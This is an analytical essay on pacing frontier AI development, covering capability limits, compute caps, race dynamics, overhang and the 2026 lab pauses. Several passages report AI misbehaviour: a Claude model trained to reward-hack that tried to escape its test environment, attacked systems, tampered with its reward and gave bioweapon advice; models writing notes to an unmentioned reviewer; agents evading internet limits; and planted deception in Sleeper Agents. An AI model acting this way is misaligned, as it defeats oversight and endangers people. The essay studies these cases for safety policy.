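A lower score means better predictions. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76. With natural logarithms, those models typically gave the correct next piece a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects further powerful abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, where the probability is about 50%, but he doesn't know what they will be.

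Pachocki admits that companies train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. A more serious weakness is that the score doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, scored about the same. A limit based on this score alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years. Pachocki proposes using other measurements as well.

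Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* also notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. They would rely on an agreement between companies, whereas Amodei wants a law.

### Caps on computing power for research

A government could also slow AI by limiting what goes into it. Larsen and Dean (2026), who both work with the AI Futures Project, propose doing this with chips in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. A company would log every job on its chips and sort the jobs by whether they helped make its models more capable. It would then publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. In their example, 64% of a company's computing power goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers and 4% to other research, including safety.

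The company would then have to move most of the first share to the other uses. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to put something more lasting in place.

An advantage of a cap is that nobody has to decide whether a particular model is safe. But an auditor still has to decide what counts as capabilities research, and much safety research also makes models more useful. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This would close a loophole but could also restrict some of the research that the delay is meant to allow.

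### Where AI Futures and Amodei disagree

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, whereas Lifland and his colleagues at AI Futures would start with one and then seek a deal with China. They think pausing first would allow more time for the negotiations and show China that the Americans are serious. If the talks failed, they would favor resuming development slowly and trying to slow China down as well.

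The disagreement is partly about how much time safety requires. Amodei hopes for a year or two. Lifland wants many years, which would outlast America's lead over China, so he thinks an international deal will probably be necessary. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* supports his narrower claim that America could slow down for a while and probably keep part of its lead.

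Amodei's "infeasible" objection has some force against the plan. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* said that AI Futures' preferred deal, a US-China pause of a couple of years, read a bit like a fairy tale. But an unlikely deal can still be worth seeking, and the group has a fallback if it fails. Amodei's objection is stronger if pausing first would do harm that lasted after development resumed.

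They also disagree about when to slow down. Amodei and OpenAI both rely partly on thresholds, and Carlsmith wants safety cases within a country. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to stop near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Stopping dangerous models also doesn't prevent thieves from taking the methods for building them. Westover thinks nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. He expects companies under commercial pressure to make weak cases and regulators to approve them, so the companies would carry on as before.

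These are good reasons not to rely on safety cases alone. But a cap or a waiting period doesn't remove the need for them, because someone eventually has to decide whether the next model is safe enough to build. AI Futures accepts this. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with simple rules and moving to harder ones. The first step would be a temporary pause. Companies would then either spend most of their computing power on customers and published safety work, or use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months before. The last step would be a legal limit on risk, with outside experts judging whether companies met it. One example given is a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed just under that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11%, so the choice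 of limit would matter a great deal.

### How much time the measures buy

AI Futures has estimated how far these measures would push back various milestones.

| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | AI able to do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
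| Waiting period of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Waiting period of 14 days | AI able to do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay of pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

These medians come from a model of how AI speeds up AI research, and Lifland stresses that the distributions are wide for the longer waiting period. The estimate for that period also generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models, so a company could use smaller upgrades immediately. The 14-day figures assume that Anthropic keeps the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over its research, but so far the company has promised only an experiment.

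Six weeks of delay can achieve so little because Anthropic delayed one training run and kept its research going. Its staff can still look for better algorithms using their existing models. When the run begins in January, they can use whatever they learned in the meantime. The company mainly loses six weeks of help from the new model.

A rough calculation, which is not the one AI Futures used, shows how small that loss might be. If the new model would make research faster by a fraction *s*, having it 42 days late sets research back by

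42 × *s* ÷ (1 + *s*) days.

The setback is a little over two days if *s* is 6% and two weeks if *s* is 50%. So the delay sets research back only slightly unless the new model is much better at research than the ones it replaces. AI Futures thinks its own estimate is slightly too low.

A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model. Researchers start using each model late, which delays the next one, and the slowdown grows as AI does more of the research.

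Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He can be right even if AI Futures is right about the two or three days, because a company can lose six weeks of its lead with customers while hardly changing the date when dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic also wanted to use the delay to protect the new model from theft and improve its alignment. If it succeeded, the delay could have made the model safer to a greater degree than the two or three days suggest.

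### Who profits from calls to slow down

Critics suspect that the companies have selfish reasons for wanting limits. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, attacked Amodei's proposals on the day they appeared. Freedom Bunker reports that he argued frontier companies can afford many lawyers, so they would write the rules and then shut out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off.

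Others have questioned the timing. Amodei's September essay came out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* raised this tension at the time. By late November the shares were trading and had fallen below their $83 offer price. On the morning of the second essay they were up about 8%, at $98.85. A call for limits could raise the price if investors took it as a sign of how powerful the models were. But one morning's trading can't show why people bought, and delaying a product would normally worry shareholders.

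Some of Amodei's proposals fit Le Pogam's charge better than others. Risk assessments and audits cost money whatever a company's size, so they would burden a newcomer to the frontier most. A waiting period hurts the leader most, because the leader has the best model to set aside. A cap on research computing likewise falls hardest on the company that spends the most on research. But rules that slow every frontier company equally might preserve their current ranking, which would benefit the leader.

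Amodei also asks for policies that a company seeking protection would probably avoid. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he doesn't want existing liability law weakened, so a company that followed every AI rule could still have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness. He would also leave states free to go further than federal law in most areas, though that is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's leaked draft bill. The provisions Anthropic supports when Congress writes a law will be better evidence of whether it is seeking protection than either essay.

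Self-interest can't explain the whole movement. The July signatories work for companies that compete with one another, though established companies can share an interest in keeping others out. AI Futures doesn't sell frontier models, and it wants far stricter limits than Amodei does. A policy can also be good even if the people recommending it have bad motives.

Le Pogam's worry about officials would remain even if Amodei's motives were pure, and some supporters of slowing share it. Westover expects that complicated safety cases would let regulators favour one company over another, and Lifland and colleagues admit that a limit on risk could fail under a malicious or incompetent government. One advantage of a fixed waiting period or a cap is that it leaves officials less to decide. Carlsmith is less worried about regulators within a country, since they could stop a project without controlling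 the AI. He suggests dividing international oversight among several institutions and setting an expiry date for their powers.

### When development could speed up again

Under Amodei's plan, some restrictions would end by themselves. A company could use its new model for research when the waiting period ended, unless the agency extended that period. A model above a capability threshold could go ahead once safety and security had caught up. Anthropic has set no public test for when its delayed training run can go ahead, other than that Anthropic itself is satisfied.

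Pachocki suggests that developers could pass the first limit and agree on the next once they reached a specific technical milestone. One milestone he suggests is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Developers now monitor many models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but he expects the main ways of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable as models improve.

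AI Futures sets a higher standard. It calls for preventing AI that could threaten humanity's existence until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely, so better monitoring alone wouldn't be enough. It would also support resuming development if China refused a deal and raced, but only because it argues that losing that race would be worse. Westover warns that waiting for safety cases could also go on too long, since an adversary might build powerful AI first.

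Carlsmith objects to demands for a formal proof of safety or near-total scientific agreement. He would instead weigh the benefits of another year of delay against its harms. He estimates that another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight we give to people now alive. If safety research stalled and the yearly reduction in risk fell below that threshold, he would see a case for going ahead even with a substantial risk remaining, because more waiting would do little to reduce it.

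## Does a careful developer speed up the others?

Whether a careful developer does harm depends heavily on how much it speeds up the whole field. Its safety work could easily make up for bringing powerful AI forward by a week, but probably not by two years.

A developer can speed up its competitors in several ways:

- It releases a better product, and they hurry to match it.
- It publishes its methods, or they work them out from the product.
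- It trains engineers who later go to work for them.
- It makes AI look profitable, which helps them raise money.
- Its safety research makes models more useful, and they use the results in their own products.

Some of these effects are smaller than they look. A company that trains engineers also hires them away from its rivals, which slows those rivals down. Extra resources also speed up research less than one might expect. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his main scenario, a lab that uses a quarter of its computing power to make models more capable gets through this period in 22.1 months, while a lab that uses half takes 18. The difference is this small partly because he assumes that four times the computing power only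 doubles the speed.

The effect of publishing research is harder to judge. In 2020, before they left OpenAI, several of Anthropic's founders helped publish the "scaling laws", which showed that language models improve predictably as their size, training data and computing power increase. Any competitor could use that result. But Gan points out that publishing can also reduce the pressure to race. If every lab published every finding immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. In practice, labs publish late and selectively, which may help their competitors without removing the reason to race.

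Some safety researchers keep their work private because of this danger. In 2018, MIRI decided not to publish most of its results by default. The essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* argues that researchers should not be so cautious, because secrecy delays AI only slightly, while they learn less from one another and the people building frontier models never see their work. A commenter preferred to decide case by case. If anyone building human-level AI will have to discover an idea anyway, a researcher can keep quiet until somebody else publishes it and then discuss it freely.

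### Human feedback and ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as safety research, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, the fastest-growing consumer product of its time. Developers ask people to compare a model's answers, train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Christiano, who worked on the technique at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, thought researchers had to get a simple alignment method working before they could study how it fails.

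In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had done little to speed up AI. He thought companies could get nearly the same results by training models to imitate good answers, and that they would have adopted human feedback sooner or later. He guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had caused much less excitement. He estimated that ChatGPT, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value, had done as much for AI research as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano thought people were excited mainly because ChatGPT was easy to use and they hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought they would have noticed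 by the time GPT-4 came out, even without ChatGPT.

OpenAI's earlier models don't settle the matter. The company trained one to imitate highly rated answers and trained its successor with reinforcement learning. Christiano thought the successor was only modestly better. Another commenter had tried the first model and found ChatGPT much better at conversation. But OpenAI may have changed other things at the same time.

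The two men came closer to agreeing when they compared figures. Habryka was thinking of $10 billion out of the $200 billion to $500 billion invested in AI in 2023. Christiano estimated that an increase of 2% to 5% might bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, and that the whole ChatGPT release had brought it forward by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted would speed up progress three to five times as much as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly into building human-level AI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that factor gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race far more.

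These are guesses, and Christiano was defending his own work. But if they are roughly right, the industry's most famous launch brought powerful AI forward by weeks, and a launch that surprised fewer people probably had a smaller effect. A developer would have to speed up the field in several ways over several years to bring powerful AI forward by many months.

Safety research can speed up AI development even when nobody intends it to help sell a product. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, said on the podcast Manifold that developers immediately use almost every advance in safety to make models more capable. Once they understand a model better, they can also make it cheaper or more powerful.

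### Racing to the precipice

Competition can make AI more dangerous even if it doesn't arrive any sooner, because a company may take fewer precautions in order to win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this:

1. There are *n* teams. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution).
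3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI.
4. With probability *s* the AI works. Otherwise it causes a disaster. Only the winner's precautions matter.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is its enmity. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

A large *µ* means that skill mostly decides the race. If *µ* is small, a team can easily overtake a more skilful one by skimping on safety.

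Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and in those races it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. At this level no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

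The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams never lowers the risk of disaster, and adding teams usually doesn't either. But adding teams can lower it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

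More surprisingly, development is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to catch up. If all the teams know each other's capability, the leader also takes risks whenever the second team is close behind.

Every team in this model is equally willing to cut corners, so none of them is a careful developer. One can add a team that always takes every precaution and solve the model again. With *µ* and enmity both at 1, and nobody knowing any capability, the results (which aren't in the 2013 paper) are:

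| Teams in the race | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| One ordinary team | 0% |
| One ordinary team and one careful team | 12% |
| Two ordinary teams | 50% |
| Two ordinary teams and one careful team | 50% |
| Three ordinary teams | 67% |

So in this model, a careful team does harm if it turns a monopoly into a race, and a lot of good if it replaces an ordinary team. It makes almost no difference if it joins two ordinary teams that are already racing, because they hardly change their behaviour and it wins only about 4% of the time. Anthropic's position in 2021 was closest to this last case, since OpenAI and Google were already building large language models. But the model's careful team takes every precaution, which no real company does, and it can't teach the others anything.

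Armstrong and colleagues mention other factors their model leaves out. Teams might know roughly how capable their rivals are, dislike some rivals more than others, or adjust their precautions as the race goes on. The model also doesn't include dates, so it can show how competition affects precautions but not whether a new team makes AI arrive sooner.

### Models that include time

Gan does model time, and in his main scenario three racing labs get through the dangerous period in 18 months. If they all followed a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months. The 18 months is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that racing labs would move at that speed. We therefore can't use the model to estimate how fast real labs race, only how much slower they might go under the common rule if his other assumptions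 hold.

Gan also finds that adding labs gives each lab more reason to accept danger for the sake of speed. A careful company would then do some harm just by being one more competitor. But he holds safety effort fixed, so in his analysis the company cannot offset that harm by being more careful or setting an example.

Competition doesn't always make rivals hurry. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms and a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, self-interest alone can make them advance only as fast as the threshold rises. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

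In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, secrecy makes restraint harder, whereas in the 2013 model ignorance was safest. The results differ because the 2013 teams choose their precautions once, while the firms in the 2026 model keep watching each other. A firm that can hide its progress can build a lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain by racing. Real companies release new AI models every few months and watch one another closely, so the 2026 result is the better guide to whether they should reveal what they have built.

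According to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), the advantage of being first can push companies to release AI too early, but a company may also wait so that others take the risks and it can learn from their experience. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether one company's launch will make the next one come sooner.

### Claude 3 and the record of releases

Anthropic's leaders seem to have once worried that their own launches could speed up the race. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic, got the impression from Amodei that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern had a similar impression. Then, in March 2024, Anthropic announced that its new Claude 3 models set "new industry benchmarks" and that the strongest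 of them beat its peers on most common tests.

In a discussion of *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a critic compared the two statements and accused Anthropic's staff of lying about the company's plans. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* is milder. Its author thinks that not advancing the frontier was Anthropic's general attitude around 2022 but never a firm public commitment, and that the company might reasonably not feel bound by it. The author was still disappointed that Anthropic hadn't cleared up the confusion.

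Two people got much the same impression, so Amodei probably said something close to it. That is a good reason to want such promises in writing. But even a broken promise wouldn't show that Claude 3 sped anyone up. GPT-4 was almost a year old by then, and OpenAI would have been working on a successor whatever Anthropic did. To measure the effect, we would need to know what release dates OpenAI had planned before it saw Claude 3, and whether it changed them afterwards.

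We can't tell from public release records whether a careful developer speeds up the others. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) found that the average gap between flagship releases across the major labs was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 so far in 2026. But the gap can also shrink because more companies are releasing models, even if none of them goes faster. If three companies each release a model every 120 days, a new one appears every 40 days on average, and with six companies one appears every 20.

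GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The study was about how often regulation had delayed models in Europe, not whether the companies were reacting to one another. Similar data could show whether releases bunch together after a strong launch, but that wouldn't prove the companies were reacting to it, because releases can bunch together for other reasons, such as companies getting new chips at about the same time.

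The best evidence may be Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude, about three months before ChatGPT came out. If Claude had come out then and caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did, the race among AI developers would have started about three months sooner. So holding it back may have delayed the race by up to three months, or not at all if few people would have noticed Claude.

No published study appears to measure how much sooner one developer's releases lead its rivals to release their own models. Nor has anyone separated the effects of a developer's publications, its former staff and the investment it attracts. Any confident estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up the field, whether by a week or a year, is therefore a guess.

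### Would somebody else have done it?

Developers and their backers often argue that if they didn't build or fund frontier AI, somebody else would, so they might as well do it carefully. Tallinn applied this reasoning to investing when he told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*).

He led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. He liked having a company that focused on safety, but he thought, "this is proliferation", because one more competitor might speed up the race. By 2023 he had concluded that his plan had failed. Anthropic and the other labs he had funded didn't sign the letter calling for a six-month pause. He still considered Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but he wasn't sure that it or anyone else should be doing such dangerous work.

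On Manifold, Tallinn said that he invested to have a voice in AI companies and kept his stakes small to avoid accelerating them. That is hard to reconcile with leading Anthropic's first big funding round. He also doesn't account for the investors he displaced, who could put their money into another AI company. If they did, his investment improved Anthropic's ownership but also increased the total amount going into AI.

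Replaceability also depends on timing. One commenter told Christiano that if others would have developed human feedback anyway, his work had made no difference. Christiano replied, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters." If a replacement would have come six months later, the first developer sped things up by six months. The same reasoning applies to benefits, so a company that says its rivals would have built its models anyway can't fairly take full credit for safety methods those rivals would also have found.

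Many people object more broadly that we should judge a rule by what happens when everyone follows it. Suppose a start-up needs ten investors and twelve are willing. Each of the twelve can truthfully say that the company would get its money without them, but if all twelve refuse, there is no company. The same goes for engineers who each say that somebody else would take the job.

This reply is strong when the people involved share the same reasons and could refuse together, but weaker when many others would never accept the rule. If twenty other investors are willing to fund a company and don't care about safety, the company will still get its money even if all the careful investors refuse, and the investors it ends up with will ask less of it.

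Refusing also has drawbacks if everyone who worries about AI does it. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* imagines that they all leave the field. The remaining experts would then mostly agree that AI isn't dangerous, and governments would be less likely to order a pause. Anthropic could survive losing any one investor or engineer, but in 2021 it might not have got far if most people who worried about AI had refused to fund it or work there. These people should therefore judge their choice partly by what they could have prevented together and by who would have taken their place.

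### A sum that could go either way

To weigh the speed-up against the benefits, suppose a careful developer brings dangerous AI forward by three months, and each month of lost preparation adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe (both numbers are invented). Suppose the developer also improves practices at other companies by setting an example, and takes business from less careful rivals.

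| Effect | Change in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Speeds up the field by 3 months | +1.5 |
| Improves practices at other companies | −1.0 |
| Displaces less careful rivals | −0.6 |
| **Total** | **−0.1** |

The developer makes the world very slightly safer. If it speeds up the field by four months instead of three, the first figure becomes 2.0 and the total becomes +0.4, so it does net harm. The total is zero at 3.2 months, so an error of about a week in estimating the speed-up is enough to change the answer. The ChatGPT estimates alone ranged from one to ten weeks.

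The benefits are no easier to estimate, and the value of a month's delay may be the most uncertain number. In the earlier example based on Carlsmith's figures, a year's delay lowered the risk by half a percentage point, or about 0.04 points a month. In Gan's main scenario, the common rule adds 51 months and lowers the risk from 75% to 4.1%, an average of 1.4 points a month. Neither figure is a measurement. With the other benefits unchanged, the developer could bring dangerous AI forward by more than three years before it did net harm if a month is worth 0.04 points, but by only five weeks if a month is worth 1.4 points.

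## Is the time gained turned into safety?

A month of delay lowers the risk only if people use it well, and some uses require advanced models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants time for alignment, interpretability and testing. He also wants the public to have time to decide how people should use AI. Security and new laws take time too.

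| Use of the time | Does it need the newest models? |
|---|---|
| Theory of how to align a superintelligence | No |
| Interpretability | Partly. Nobody can fully explain much older models either |
| Studying how capable agents misbehave | Yes |
| Evaluation | Designing tests often doesn't. Running them on a new model does |
| Protecting models from theft | No, though good models can help find weaknesses |
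| Laws, treaties and public deliberation | No |

Security work could have started years ago. Anthropic said publicly during its November delay that it had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trained sensitive models on isolated computers, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) welcomed the effort but said the industry had needed it for a long time.

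Laws also take months or years to pass, however good the models are. But politicians may not use the time until a model frightens them. No pause followed the 2023 letter, whereas Sanders and Casar responded to the 2026 break-ins with a bill.

### Would a pause in 2023 have been wasted?

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

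Later research by Anthropic supports him. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly. Researchers deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's real training environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring) in which a model could cheat. They then put it in simulated situations, some based on that summer's incidents. The model tried to break out of its simulated test environment, attacked other simulated systems, tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

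No model from 2023 could have carried out such long attacks, so researchers could not have studied them directly. They also could not have seen what Mythos Preview did during training in February 2026, when it began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic says it discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

But Amodei's comparison goes too far. In "Sleeper Agents", which Anthropic published in January 2024, a model concealed a planted aim during tests. The models used can't have been newer than that, so researchers were able to study a kind of deception on models from about the time of the proposed pause, although they had to plant it themselves. Biologists also learned much of what they know about genes from bacteria, even though bacteria are useless for psychology.

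Small models are still useful subjects for safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied fixes for deception, flattery and eight other failures, mainly in models with about two to seven billion parameters (adjustable internal values). One was Google's Gemma-2-2B, which is far weaker than GPT-4. The fixes also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those on which they were developed. But AI agents built with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found the fixes, and nobody had agents that good in 2023. Safety research may therefore need a frontier model to carry it out, even when the models being studied are small.

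Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher, made a broader argument in her 2023 essay "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire". She thought alignment research improves when researchers try a method on a real model, see how it fails and try again. During a pause, they could test their ideas only on models like GPT-4 or weaker. She argued that the field had already been through something like a pause, in the years before capable language models existed, and that its research in those years was poor.

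That comparison is weak, because very few people worked on alignment in those years and they had no language models worth studying. In 2023 they had GPT-4, which nobody understood and which interpretability researchers could have usefully studied for years. "Pause Giant AI Experiments" also proposed using the time to write shared safety rules, which doesn't require a newer model.

Even so, Belrose's point about feedback is sound for problems that appear only in more capable models. A longer pause in 2023 could have produced better security, more theory and perhaps some laws, but probably not much knowledge of how agents behave when they can hack. It would have helped more if safety mainly lacks theory and government action than if researchers mainly need to observe dangerous behaviour to fix it.

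### How overhang builds up

Belrose also expected a pause to make progress more sudden once it ended, because of overhang. It works like this:

1. A rule stops developers from training models larger than today's.
2. Factories keep making chips, and researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each one.
3. Nobody may use these gains for a larger model, so they accumulate.
4. The rule ends, and a developer uses them all in one training run.
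5. The new model is much more capable than the last, and nobody has had experience with the models that would have come between them.

Suppose the chips available for a training run triple each year, which is an invented figure. Suppose also that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith cites. Better methods are then worth a factor of about 2.8 a year. If chips and methods both improve at these rates for *t* years, the effective computing power grows by a factor of

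(3 × 2.8)^*t*.

This table shows how much more effective computing power a developer would have when the pause ended than when it began:

| What the rule stops | After six months | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs only | 2.9 times | 72 times |
| Larger runs and growth in chips | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| Larger runs and research on methods | 1.7 times | 9 times |
| All three | No more | No more |

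On these assumptions, developers would reach 72 times after two years with or without a pause. With a pause, they get there in one step, so people lose the chance to learn from intermediate models, but they have had two years to prepare.

In a comment on Grace's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that more computing power and better methods would make it easier for a future misaligned AI to take over, even without a sudden jump. If dangerous AI arrives two years later, when the world has nine times as many chips, it could run about nine times as many copies of itself. The delay must therefore improve people's defences enough to make up for this.

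Overhang most weakens the case for short pauses that stop only training. Chips still arrive and researchers keep working, so developers can soon make up most of the lost time. For example, if Lifland's group is right that Anthropic's six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, developers would recover about 94% of it. According to UA.News, Amodei admits that smaller-scale research will offset some of the delay, but by no means all of it.

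A long pause on training would probably build up less overhang than the table suggests. Investors would have less reason to pay for training chips that nobody could use, although they could still buy chips to serve customers. Researchers would also find it harder to improve methods they couldn't test at full size.

The argument mostly fails if the rules also limit chips and research, because little would then accumulate. The proposed ten-year halt on making training chips would limit the hardware, but researchers could still find better methods. Larsen and Dean's cap would slow research, but companies would keep buying chips to serve customers and could switch them to training if the cap ended.

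Governments could also avoid a sudden jump by ending a pause in steps. If they doubled the permitted computing power every three months, the full 72-fold increase would take about a year and a half, and developers would have to build intermediate models first. But governments would have to keep controlling the pace after the pause, which is harder than setting an end date.

### The pauses of July to September 2026

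Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some work in the summer of 2026 after their models attacked outside systems. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was the second of the leading labs to disclose a pause in advanced training. The companies' own accounts are the main source for what stopped and what changed.

| Company | Work that stopped | For how long | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models by outside partners | Until some time before 31 August | New rules for isolating and monitoring the tests |
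| Anthropic | Its own hacking tests of unreleased models | "Briefly" | Better isolation, and an automatic monitor that blocks attempts to escape |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, and longer for some | A similar monitor for training |
| OpenAI | Some training | Two weeks | Stricter security and wider monitoring of models' reasoning |

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported the pause on 18 August. Much of the work on Astra, OpenAI's newest model, stayed paused for longer because it didn't yet meet the new security standard. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. The Press Trust of India reported that in late September the company announced a broader pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, after an agent got around limits on internet access. The Associated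 Press reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards.

Anthropic blamed its incidents partly on poor operational security and partly on alignment problems. Its models seemed to have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they would do harm to complete a narrow task. The new monitors and barriers mainly address the security failures. At the end of August, Anthropic was still investigating why the models behaved this way.

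The pauses also revealed problems with Anthropic's pre-release tests, which the company later admitted had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules, to see whether a model would break them. These tests are an improvement, but they target a failure that has already happened.

An earlier freeze at Anthropic is a better example of how time can improve alignment. In April the company stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It had been making changes faster than it could check them, and had accidentally trained some models on their chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and put them back into use only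 after fixing them. Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse incidents, and that the flaws staff missed contributed to the incidents that did happen.

This suggests that a short pause can be useful when a company has a backlog of known problems. In the same month, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, privacy and reliability work. Axios mentioned the transfer in its report on the summer pauses, but according to Anthropic, it happened before the incidents.

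Outsiders could check little of this while it was happening. Anthropic was planning a review by METR and had not yet begun its arrangement with embedded evaluators. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that, in Anthropic's published reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

It is even harder to check what would have happened without a pause. When Amodei announced the November delay, one of StanislavKrym's commenters asked whether Anthropic might just have finished a round of pretraining and be moving on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose such a pretence. Anthropic's statement to investors in October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month is better evidence, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.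 For that reason, even Tech Trenches, a harsh critic of the company, believes that Anthropic rescheduled something. Evaluators could settle more of these questions if they saw the original schedules and records of how the company used its chips.

### Ten failures that AI agents could reduce

Many plans for using the time gained depend on AI doing alignment research, and Chen and colleagues tested a simple version of this. One of the researchers was in Anthropic's fellowship programme and another works at the company, so this is partly Anthropic's research on its own model.

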